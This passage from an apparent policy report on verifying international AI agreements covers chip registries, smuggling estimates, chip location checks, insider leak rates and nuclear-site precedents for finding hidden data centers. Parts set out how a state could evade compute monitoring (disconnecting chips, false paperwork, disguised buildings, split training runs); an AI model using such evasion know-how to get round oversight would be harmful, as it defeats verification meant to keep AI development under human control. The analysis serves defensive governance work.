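The uncertainty in production may well exceed 5%. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times as much. Errors in the estimates for separate products partly cancel when Epoch AI adds the estimates, but an error in a shared assumption, such as the average price of an Nvidia chip, does not.

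Some errors affect the remainder less. Epoch AI calculates most owners' holdings as shares of sales, so an overestimate of Nvidia's sales raises those holdings in proportion. If all the figures were 5% too high, the remainder would be wrong by only about 0.2 million. It would be wrong by the full million if none of the missing chips went to the known owners, as would happen if a manufacturer left some production out of its accounts.

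Epoch AI's data also omit some chips, because they cover only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and begin in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the rest. Scher and colleagues would also collect records from Intel and smaller makers such as Cerebras and Groq, which would add to the total. Epoch AI's total still includes retired chips, but it expects them to be few because most of the stock is so new.

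Under an agreement, the number of broken chips would also need checking, because an owner could report working chips as scrapped and move them elsewhere. Scher and colleagues propose that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction.

### Counting at the factory

Nvidia and Google design their chips but rely on a handful of companies to make them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the main ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors and does most of the packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make chips with features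 below 14 nanometres in 2023, and considers a registry far more practical because there are so few.

Having few suppliers also lets inspectors check one count against another. Each model of chip needs a fixed amount of silicon, packaging and memory. If Nvidia declared 5% fewer chips than it made, its declaration would not match TSMC's packaging records or the memory makers' sales. To hide the gap, it would have to get companies in several countries to falsify their records. Epoch AI already estimates how much of these three inputs each leading designer used in every quarter of 2024 and 2025. Inspectors with access to the companies' own records could make the same estimates much more precisely.

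*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, describes what a chip registry would record. Chipmakers would report how many chips they produce, their specifications and who bought them. Later holders would report each chip's movements, owner and declared use. Suppliers of chip-manufacturing equipment would also report, to make it harder to equip a secret factory.

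Koopmanschap and Barten think that a regime along these lines would be technically sufficient for new chips. They argue that a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because of its size and complexity, and that inspectors could halt production at the few existing plants as a last resort. They don't consider legal or commercial issues, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

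That last omission matters most for Chinese chips. The US government can press TSMC for its records, but Huawei designs and sells its Ascend chips in China, which might itself be the violator. Outsiders therefore have to estimate Huawei's output from its supplies, mainly high-bandwidth memory, which is the main constraint on production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese-made memory, the figure could stay near 1% through 2028.

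If Nvidia makes 10 to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei makes an estimated 4% as many, Huawei's output would be 400,000 to 800,000. If Huawei made one and a half times that estimate, the uncounted chips would amount to 200,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, enough for two to four sites of 100,000 each. Some Huawei chips perform worse in practice than their rated operations per second, so a count in H100-equivalents may exaggerate how useful the missing chips would be.

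### Smuggled chips

Factory records show only the first sale, and many chips can disappear between the first buyer and the last. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia did not mistake smugglers' purchases for those of its largest customers, so most of these chips fall in the "other" category of the ownership data and would make up about a fifth of it.

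Epoch AI estimates the figure in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI guesses, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators and journalists detect around 25% of smuggling, which would put the total at 1.1 million. It allows for detection rates from 10% to 80%, which would put the total between 2.8 million and 350,000. After discounting allegations that may be false or exaggerated, Epoch AI arrives at a median of 530,000.

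The second method starts with sellers in China, where reselling the chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies an estimated number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each handles in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who import directly. This gives a median of 700,000.

The two results are close, but both depend heavily on guesses, and their ranges span nearly a factor of ten. Other estimates offer less independent support than they seem to. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk built on their work to estimate a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI took much of its vendor model from them.

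The best-documented case is similar to using the accounting method on a single company. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 chips equal roughly 111,000 H100-equivalents, enough for one of the largest hidden sites this report considers. No court has established that they went to China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. It also warned that its findings almost certainly understate the diversion of chips, because they are based on six months of government records.

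In another case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers through a front company. In the indictment, they state explicitly that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Supermicro's sales records are among those Scher and colleagues would use to find existing chips, but these records would presumably list the front company as the customer. Inspectors would have to visit the buyer to discover that the servers were gone.

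Customs records offer a check that doesn't depend on sellers' honesty. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would buy around 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price implied by the Supermicro case, about $18,000 each. Some of those servers may contain no AI chips, and two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

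Customs data also suggest that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China. Adding the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to the 1.12 million that Chinese customers bought openly gives 1.8 million, or about 9% of the end-2025 total. Because the two estimates are close, a very large error in China's total is less likely. Uncertainty about smuggling gives a range of 1.4 to 2.7 million. Most of these chips are surely in ordinary commercial use, but a searcher concerned with a Chinese government project should start from this range rather than the global remainder of a million.

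### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for secret data centers, partly because a state could split 100,000 H100s among 20 small sites. A registry that covered all 100,000 would show the same number of missing chips no matter how many sites the state used.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) adds that spreading a training run over many sites wastes computing power, so the violator needs more chips than it would at a single site and leaves a larger gap in the registry. More sites also give searchers more chances to find one. If they had a 5% chance of finding each of 20 sites, and the chances were independent, they would find at least one 64% of the time.

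A registry can still be wrong about where a chip is, as the Megaspeed case suggests. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed in 2024 that chips prove their own location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

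If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 km of that server. A chip in Beijing would need at least 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 4,500 km away. The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer unless someone extracts the chip's key and uses it to answer from another machine.

This check would show which country or region a chip is in, but usually not which building. The owner of a hidden data center would disconnect the chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* argues that authorities would notice if a large number stopped responding. They would also have to distinguish those chips from ones that were broken, switched off or waiting to be installed. If 1% of 20 million chips were unresponsive for ordinary reasons, that would be 200,000 chips, twice the 100,000 in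 Scher and Thiergart's example. Inspectors could make this easier by requiring owners to report each unresponsive chip and by checking a sample in person.

The same arithmetic can be used inside declared sites. Under what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, an operator shows that the verified work adds up to nearly everything the chips could have done, leaving too little capacity for a banned training run. This is difficult in practice because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In their example, a run declared as 10^25 operations actually uses 1.5 × 10^25. The undeclared 5 × 10^24 operations are five times the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, so an inspector who accepted "repeated calculations" as an explanation without checking could miss a violation.

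The main objection to relying on tracking is that it can't find chips that left the factory before tracking began. For those chips, searchers have only old records and physical searches. Sales records would identify the first buyer of most chips, and inspectors could ask that buyer to produce them. If the buyer has resold the chips, closed down or lied, searchers are left with only a count of the missing chips.

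Onni Aarne and James Petrie are more optimistic in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). They propose a census of existing chips using makers' records and government registries, followed by a recall of some chips to add security hardware. They favor a low size threshold for registration because a registry costs little and would make stricter rules easier to impose later. They expect these measures to reduce unaccounted-for computing power to a level comparable with marginal sources such as consumer graphics chips, but they give no number. The smuggling cases also suggest that owners with the most to hide would be the least likely to answer a census.

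The number of older chips left untracked depends on when tracking starts. If the census missed 2% of all chips, a tracking regime that began at the end of 2025 would have left about 400,000 H100-equivalents untracked. At current growth, a regime that begins at the end of 2026 would leave about a million untracked.

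## Insiders, purchases and intercepted communications

A registry may show that 100,000 chips are missing, but not where they are. The people who poured the concrete, connected the transformers and installed the servers know the location, and their work leaves orders, invoices and payments behind. A single electrician could give a searcher the address of a site that looks like a factory in satellite images and electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller sites offer fewer such chances, because they employ fewer people and attract less attention.

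### How many people a large site needs

No one has published a headcount for a secret AI data center, so an estimate has to start from those of publicly announced projects. Microsoft expected its Fairwater project in Wisconsin to employ about 3,000 construction workers at peak and about 500 permanent staff when it opened. Meta announced about 5,000 and 500 for its Louisiana campus. Companies publish these numbers partly to win local support, so they may be too high. Both sites will also draw several times the 100 to 150 MW that 100,000 H100s need.

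Scaling down gives perhaps 1,000 builders at the peak for a site of that size. Electricians, pipefitters and concrete crews come and go, so two or three times as many people might work there in total before it opens. Operating staff are easier to estimate. Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and each person works about 40 and takes holidays. Twenty to 40 such posts would need 100 to 200 people.

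The AI developers add to the number of people involved. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that companies named for three well-known models: 287 for GPT-4 (not counting Microsoft's staff), 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. The "core" contributors numbered 85, 222 and 712, respectively.

| Group | Rough number | What they would know |
|---|---|---|
| Builders and installers | 2,000–3,000 | The address, and that the building has unusual power and cooling |
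| Operating staff | 100–200 | The address, and that the building holds AI chips |
| AI developers | 100–1,250 | The project, but perhaps not the address |
| Officials, buyers and suppliers' staff | A few hundred (a guess) | Some of the orders and payments |

Perhaps 500 people would understand the whole secret, and 3,000 or more would know a useful part of it. Hiding the site adds to these numbers. Baker and colleagues say that an underwater site might require one of the few companies that have built one, and that putting a data center underground or inside a disguised building would probably take more accomplices than building openly. They also expect AI to take over some of the engineering, which would shrink the third group but not the first two.

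### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower is an insider who reports a violation. A single report can provide everything a searcher needs, including the site's address and purpose, and documents that would convince others.

Governments already pay for such reports in other fields. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite three people who received $83 million for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds, a case the bank settled for $415 million. For AI, they propose similar rewards, anonymous channels, legal support and protection that works across borders. Baker and colleagues also propose asylum, which would matter more than job protection to someone whose employer is the government breaking the agreement.

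A whistleblower also needs a safe way to report. Encrypted internet tools don't help someone who works under video surveillance or on a computer the state has compromised. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that each state regularly send relevant employees to a building that foreign inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could tell who had talked. Inspectors would show the employees their employer's declarations and ask whether these matched what they knew.

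Interviewing staff would work better at a declared laboratory than for a hidden site, because a state won't send inspectors the staff of a data center that it denies having. Inspectors could look for missing people in publication records and on social media, but they would notice an absent researcher more easily than an absent electrician. They might learn more from employees of declared companies, such as an engineer whose firm installed transformers at an address that appears on no list. Some of these companies are too large for inspectors to interview everyone. Baker and colleagues give about 100,000 employees each for TSMC and Amazon's cloud business.

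Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to come forward because states would sign a strict agreement only if many people were already worried about AI. But a state that cheats can choose staff who aren't worried, or who think the other side is cheating too. Large rewards for whistleblowers would attract false reports. Baker and colleagues would pay a reward only after the report was independently confirmed, so inspectors would still have to get into the building.

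### Recruited sources, interviews and missing researchers

Intelligence agencies can recruit people who work at a site, or who know someone who does, instead of waiting for volunteers. Scher and Thiergart rate human intelligence as highly feasible within a year, but the rating is about how soon a state could start, not how often it would succeed.

Inspectors could also interview people openly. Scher and colleagues list researchers, data center operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors as people whose accounts might reveal an undeclared site. Interviewers would look for answers that contradict each other or the official records, but a small, well-rehearsed group could avoid this. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends research on lie detection to make it harder to deceive interviewers. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend such research because governments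 could abuse the technology.

Scher and colleagues also propose sting operations, in which agents pose as sellers of unregistered chips. Such stings could catch a company or a criminal group but probably not a government that already owns its chips.

The activities of known researchers offer another lead. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. An analyst today could look for AI researchers who stop publishing, leave their jobs without a new employer or move to the same remote town. A halt in publishing is a weaker clue now because AI companies already keep much of their research private. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight verification proposals and found that five include whistleblower protections, while only two include monitoring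 where researchers work.

Flyorov had also discovered a project but not its location. AI researchers can work far from their chips, so identifying the team may not help an analyst find the data center. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts that covert AI research will be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because it needs relatively few chips, and chips and data centers are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint.

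### Calculating how long a secret lasts

People often dismiss large conspiracies on the grounds that somebody would have talked, which *Can you keep a secret?* (2022) calls the argument from loose lips. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned it into a formula in order to show that hoaxes such as a faked Moon landing would have come out long ago. He assumes that each insider has the same small probability p of exposing the secret in a given year, whether by accident or on purpose. If N people know the secret, the yearly rate of exposure φ and the probability L that the secret is out after t years are

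φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders exposed, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | Insiders assumed | Years until exposure | Leaks per million insiders per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
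| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

The next table uses the same formula for a hidden data center that takes two years to build and runs for one. It gives the probability of a leak in those three years for the two headcounts estimated above.

| Insiders | At the lowest leak rate | At the highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 3.6% | 79% |

Estimates of whether the secret would leak range from almost certainly not to probably, mostly because the leak rates differ by a factor of 60. Much of that difference depends on whom Grimes counted as insiders. For PRISM he counted the agency's entire staff, though he acknowledges that far fewer people would have known about the program. He did this deliberately, to favor the conspirators. If only 1,000 people knew, the PRISM rate would be 30 times higher, and the chance of a leak among 3,000 data center insiders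 would rise from 3.6% to 60%.

The formula also has a smaller flaw. Because φ is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so the formula gives even a million careless insiders a 37% chance of keeping a secret for a year. Letting the leak rate grow in proportion to the number of insiders raises the 79% in the table to 89% and barely changes the other figures.

Critics also found that the original paper used the wrong equation for groups that shrink as members die or leave. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced it five weeks later and noted that the results for groups of constant size still held. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), one critic wrote that without the flawed equations only a standard probability curve remained, and that the numbers Grimes put into it were "completely unsupportable".

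Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that nobody knows what share of secrets fail, because nobody can list the ones that have never come out. Leak rates taken only from exposed cases will therefore tend to be too high. Grimes's generous headcounts bias his leak rate downward, and no one can say which error is larger. Hagen also notes that many conspiracies need secrecy for only a limited time. A site with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^25 operations in three days, and a leak after that would come too late to prevent the violation.

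### Why a state program may leak at a different rate

All three of Grimes's secrets were American, and all three came out through someone who took the story to outsiders in a country with a free press. Even there, insiders' complaints could go unheard for years. Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors at the FBI from 1992 on, but the public learned of the problem only in 1998. A scientist in an authoritarian state's secret military program might lose access, or be punished more severely, after the first such letter.

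States also choose and watch the people they trust with secrets. After Edward Snowden exposed PRISM in 2013, the National Security Agency began to treat every employee as a possible risk, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* The agency required two people to approve sensitive actions and monitored staff for unusual behaviour. Grimes's model doesn't account for such changes. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* explains that the model is memoryless, meaning that the chance of a leak next year doesn't depend on what has happened before.

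States can also divide the work so that few people understand it. A crew could install a cooling plant believing it was for a chemical works. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, a liaison between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s, who described how officials split up plans to limit the damage from any one leak.

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, shows why it matters who receives a leak. It employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom didn't know what they were making. With that many insiders for three years, even Grimes's lowest rate gives a 71% chance of exposure. The American public didn't learn of the project until August 1945, but by then Soviet intelligence had obtained the design of the plutonium bomb from spies at Los Alamos. A model based on scandals in the press is a poor guide to the chance that a rival government recruits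 one well-placed scientist, which matters more for a hidden data center.

### Purchases

A site with 100,000 H100s contains 12,500 eight-chip servers and, scaling up the published network design for 8,192 chips, at least 3,600 large switches. It needs 100 to 150 air-cooled chillers of about 1 MW each to remove 100 to 150 MW of heat, and 40 to 60 medium-sized transformers of 2.5 MW each to supply the power. A supplier's order book would show what was sold, to whom and where it went. Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' public statements and private documents to find hidden sites, but only as a supplement to other methods, because a determined state could get around it.

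The chillers and transformers would be the least revealing purchases. Hospitals, factories and power companies buy the same equipment, and a state could order it through a state-owned utility over several years. Large numbers of very fast network switches would be more suspicious, because few customers other than AI data centers and big cloud companies need them. A 10 MW site would need a tenth as much of everything as a 100 MW site, and about as much cooling and power equipment as a large factory.

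Customs officers record equipment that crosses a border. Wasil and colleagues would look for imports to a region that far exceed the needs of its declared facilities. They point to Blue Lantern, a US State Department program that checks the buyers of American defence exports before approving a licence, before shipment and after delivery. Checks after delivery work only if the buyer's government lets the officials in. Wasil and colleagues also note that a state could avoid customs records by making chips at home or using older ones. China makes its own transformers, chillers and network switches, so a Chinese site might need few imports other than chips, which smugglers have already shown they can supply.

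### Money and company records

The chips alone would cost $1.8 billion at about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the price implied by the Supermicro case. Wasil and colleagues propose having banks report unusually large purchases of AI hardware, as they already report suspected money laundering, and comparing those reports with customs data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also proposes looking for payments to rent chips or hire staff. In the early 2010s, one American bank's report of suspicious activity led investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds.

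A more ambitious version would combine these payments with other public information, much as anti-money-laundering systems map criminal networks. Analysts would link ownership chains and new shell companies with server imports, building permits, requests for grid connections, job advertisements and water use. No single entry would prove anything, but a company with no history that leases an industrial site, asks for 50 MW and imports servers through three intermediaries would deserve a closer look.

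The comparison with money laundering is only partly encouraging. American banks and other firms file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, far more than investigators can follow up, and the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize well under 1% of laundered money. A search for data centers would also produce many false alarms. If a system reviewed 100,000 large building projects a year and wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have to examine 1,000 innocent sites a year to find one or two hidden data centers, if there were any.

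Banks also file reports because their own government will fine them if they don't. A government that runs a secret project can tell its banks not to report it, or pay from a secret budget. The United States spends about $100 billion a year on intelligence, so $1.8 billion would be under 2% of one year's budget. Honest companies would also resist the collection of this much commercial data, and the countries that agreed to share it would probably be those with the least to hide. The system would be most useful against private violators and states that have to buy abroad.

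### Shell companies as a test

American data center developers often try to keep their projects secret. Meta, for example, used a holding company called Wildcat LLC. These projects are the closest available test of whether records reveal an owner who doesn't want publicity. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes how three people at Cleanview, which sells data on energy projects, spent most of a summer finding more than 500 planned American sites.

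The team began with the state environmental permits that operators often need to run backup diesel generators. In Texas they found 312 pages about OpenAI's Stargate project under the name Longhorn Data Center. They then checked the developers' websites, because a developer who hides one project may advertise others to attract tenants. One permit could lead to another 20 sites this way. Publicly traded companies gave capacities and dates in filings to investors. Local reporters who had attended county meetings on land use supplied more information, and in New Albany, Ohio, the search could lead to an official list of every planned project.

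Cleanview doesn't estimate how many sites it missed, and no one has a complete list to check its data against. State and local disclosure laws differ, as 404 Media notes, so some construction records never become public. Epoch AI's analysts often can't tell which AI company is using a data center even after studying the building. The Federation of American Scientists advises against relying on permits and company publications alone.

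The larger limit is that these companies were hiding only their names, or hiding their plans only until the land deal was done. They expected to announce the site eventually, and they still applied for permits and described their generators truthfully because they could lose the project if they lied to a regulator. The search therefore shows that a shell company does little to hide a data center when the rest of the paperwork is honest.

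A state that hides its own data center can remove most of this evidence. It can exempt the site from environmental permits, keep the builder off the stock exchange and stop local newspapers from reporting on the land. It can also issue a complete set of false papers describing the site as a chemical plant, which would look more normal than missing papers. Foreign suppliers' records, satellite images and the memories of people who worked there would remain, mostly outside its control. Removing the evidence would be harder for some states, such as the United States, where a federal project would usually involve private contractors, local officials and courts that the government doesn't control.

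### Intercepted communications

Signals intelligence is the interception of communications, and cyber intelligence comes from breaking into computers. Watching a data center's traffic from outside would reveal little with either method. The heavy traffic between chips during training stays inside the building, as Koopmanschap and Barten explain, and only occasional downloads, software updates and copies of the model need to cross the public internet. An owner can eliminate even that traffic by disconnecting the training network entirely, but researchers must then travel to the site, which gives intelligence services a chance to follow or recruit them.

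Splitting a training run among several sites would create more outside traffic. If each site sent a full set of updates for a model with a trillion parameters (its adjustable internal values) every hour, at two bytes per parameter, its traffic would average about 4.4 gigabits a second. A single optical fibre can carry far more than that, and encrypted traffic of this size could pass for a company's file backups.

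Interception is more likely to work against the people around a site. Contractors send emails about deliveries, officials discuss budgets, and a utility's engineers keep accurate maps of their lines. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies target AI developers, data centers and chip producers. Hacking could uncover the real records when a state gives inspectors false ones, so cyber intelligence is one of the few methods that false paperwork doesn't defeat. The owner can respond by using couriers, keeping files on paper and dividing work among separate contractors, but all of these slow the project.

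Intercepts are also hard to use as proof. A government that publishes one may lose the source, and other countries can't easily check it. In February 2003 the United States played intercepted Iraqi phone calls to the UN Security Council as evidence of hidden weapons that turned out not to exist. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that methods that need no cooperation can show another state's broad activities, such as its investment in computing and power, but can't reliably show what its computers are doing. Such evidence would be enough to raise suspicion about a building, but inspectors might still have to establish that it held AI chips.

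### What the agencies can do is classified

Governments don't publish how often their intelligence agencies find or miss hidden facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten say that the smallest site searchers could detect depends on what agencies achieve by combining all their methods, which is hard to estimate from public information. Public calculations can't remove this uncertainty. If satellite images, electricity data and chip records together gave a 40% chance of finding a site, and intelligence gave an independent chance q, the combined chance would be 40% + 60% × q. That is 46% if q is 10% and 88% if q is 80%, and nothing in the open literature rules out either value.

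Known cases don't settle the question either. Agencies may keep a success secret to protect the source, while a serious failure can lead to a public inquiry. But agencies also have reason to publicise successes that make them look good, so the publicly known cases could be biased in either direction.

The owner of a hidden site doesn't know q either. A state can measure its own electricity records and check its buildings against satellite images, but it can't be sure which contractor has talked or whose email a rival is reading. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some details of a verification system secret, so that a state considering a violation would have to worry about methods it hadn't prepared for.

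## How hidden nuclear facilities were found

Governments have released partial accounts of several secret nuclear plants. These cases are the best available evidence on how long a state can hide a large technical site from rivals with strong reasons to look for it.

Intelligence agencies did most of the searching. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities without these inspectors noticing. Their inspection agreements dealt mainly with declared facilities. Experts think the negotiators left this gap partly because they expected intelligence agencies to find and report any secret plants. Koopmanschap and Barten see a similar imbalance in eight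 proposals for verifying AI agreements, which focus more on controlling known data centers than on finding unknown ones.

### Six sites and their delays

Five of the six sites below were for enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. The sixth, Al-Kibar, was a reactor that could have made plutonium. The delays are measured from the start of construction.

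| Site | Construction began | Agencies knew its purpose | Public learned of it | Delay to agencies (years) | Delay to public (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarmiya, Iraq | About 1987 | Mid-1991 | July 1991 | 4 | 4 |
| Natanz, Iran | 2000–2001 | By mid-2002 | August 2002 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Fordow, Iran | 2002–2007 | 2008–2009 | September 2009 | 1–7 | 2–7 |
| Al-Kibar, Syria | 2001 | Spring 2007 | April 2008 | 6 | 7 |
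| Yongbyon centrifuge hall, North Korea | 2009 | Not disclosed | November 2010 | Unknown | 1.5 |
| Kangson, North Korea (suspected) | About 2002 | Not disclosed | 2018 | Unknown | 16 |

Some of these dates are disputed. Iran told inspectors that it began building Fordow in 2007. But the Institute for Science and International Security (2019), a Washington research group, put the start as early as 2002, based on Iranian nuclear documents that Israel seized in 2018. One picture in those documents shows the site in 2004 or earlier. If the earlier date is right, the plant stayed secret for more than twice as long as Iran's account implies, even though several intelligence agencies were watching the country closely.

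Intelligence agencies may also know about a site long before they tell anyone. According to The Washington Times (2008), American officials kept their intelligence on al-Kibar from the public for seven months after Israel bombed it, because they feared provoking Syria into a war. The IAEA learned of the reactor only after the bombing. Inspectors enforcing an AI agreement could also learn of a hidden data center long after a member state had found it.

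### First clues and confirmation

| Site | First clue to its purpose | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Tarmiya | A defector's account, after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War | Inspectors' photographs of the equipment on trucks; Iraq's admission |
| Natanz | An opposition group's press conference, at least for the public | Commercial satellite images; an IAEA visit in 2003 |
| Fordow | Reportedly a British source inside the Iranian government | Iran's letter to the IAEA; an IAEA visit in October 2009 |
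| Al-Kibar | Signs of nuclear dealings with North Korea, then photographs from the ground | Uranium particles in soil samples, after the bombing |
| Yongbyon hall | North Korea showed it to visiting American scientists | The same visit |
| Kangson | American intelligence that reached the press | None; no inspector has been inside |

People or documents seem to have revealed the purpose of Tarmiya, Natanz, Fordow and al-Kibar, and satellite images then supported the sources' accounts at the last three. There is no public sign that images alone established the purpose of any of the six. Baker reaches a similar conclusion from the IAEA's investigations of undeclared facilities in four countries. In three of them, the IAEA acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the fourth, it had special powers after the war.

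Syria's reactor at Al-Kibar was visible for years before American officials knew what it was. They told reporters that they had collected information on nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea since 2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. They noticed the building in autumn 2006 and considered it "enigmatic", according to a diplomatic cable published by Scoop (2008), but concluded that it was a reactor only in spring 2007, when Israeli officials brought them further intelligence. NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)* describes photographs, reportedly taken at the site, that show reactor parts and the construction of extra outer walls. This simple disguise hid the building's resemblance to a North Korean reactor from above until someone obtained pictures from the ground.

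Tarmiya is the closest match to a data center. It enriched uranium with large electromagnets, which need a great deal of electricity. Iraq powered the plant through buried cables from a substation several kilometres away. The substation's capacity was about 150 MW, roughly what 100,000 H100s would need. The plant stood inside a military zone, so it didn't need a conspicuous fence of its own. American agencies watched Iraq closely before the war and still didn't recognise the plant.

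The public story of a discovery can also be wrong. *Was Iran really racing for nukes?* (2025) repeats the usual account that an Iranian opposition group revealed Natanz at a press conference in 2002. But Baker is persuaded by the argument that American intelligence had already told the IAEA about the site. An agency that wants to protect a source has reason to let someone else make the announcement, so the table may give human sources and private groups too much or too little credit.

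### Years of delay and months of training

Agencies took about four years on average to find the four nuclear sites for which the delay is known, using the midpoint of each range. By comparison, a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents can finish a training run of 10^27 operations in 289 days and one of 10^25 operations in three days.

The comparison also has to include construction, because searchers can look for a site before it runs. Suppose a hidden data center had the same chance of discovery each year as these nuclear sites, and that this chance never changed. With an average delay of four years, the probability of finding it within t years is

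1 − e^(−t/4)

If the owner takes two years to build the site and then starts a 10^27 run, t is 2.8 and searchers have a 50% chance of finding it before the run ends. For a 10^25 run the chance is 39%. xAI says it installed the first 100,000 chips of Colossus in 122 days. A state that built at this pace and then trained for three days would have an 8% chance of being found before the run ended.

Searchers had more time to find nuclear facilities because the facilities took years to become dangerous. Natanz began enriching uranium in 2006, four years after it was exposed, and Fordow began about two years after it was exposed. American officials thought the reactor at al-Kibar could have been only weeks from operating when Israel destroyed it, six years after construction began. If an AI data center stayed hidden for six years, its owner could finish several of the largest training runs and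 move the chips elsewhere.

The four-year average could also be too pessimistic. Agencies now have far better satellite images than they had in 1991, and they might search harder for data centers under an agreement that made finding them a priority. But the average could instead be too optimistic, because it includes only sites that somebody found.

### Sites missing from the record

These cases don't show what share of hidden sites are found, because the table can't include sites that stayed secret. Each row of the next table assumes that searchers eventually find a different share of hidden sites and never find the rest. Every row produces the same four discoveries, with an average delay of four years.

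| Share of hidden sites ever found | Hidden sites there must have been | Never found | Chance of finding the data center before a 10^27 run ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | 5 | 1 | 40% |
| 50% | 8 | 4 | 25% |
| 10% | 40 | 36 | 5% |

The last column multiplies the earlier 50% by the share of sites that searchers ever find. The known cases are as consistent with a 5% chance as with a 50% one, so choosing between the rows requires other evidence.

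Iraq offers some evidence of how many nuclear sites intelligence agencies miss, because its defeat gave inspectors enough access to compile a nearly complete list. When the air war began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later found more than 20 that had been part of the weapons programme. By this count, agencies had recognised less than 10% of the sites, though some were minor. A single case from more than 30 years ago is a poor basis for a general rate, but it is the only one here with a known total.

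Baker gives two reasons to think few nuclear programmes remain undiscovered. States that build a bomb usually want others to know, since a secret weapon deters nobody. Governments also change, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors did. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built six bombs and dismantled them. These reasons make the 10% row less plausible for nuclear weapons programmes, but they are weaker evidence about individual buildings. They would also be weaker for AI, because a state could use a secretly trained model for research or hacking without telling anyone, and announcing the model would mean admitting a violation.

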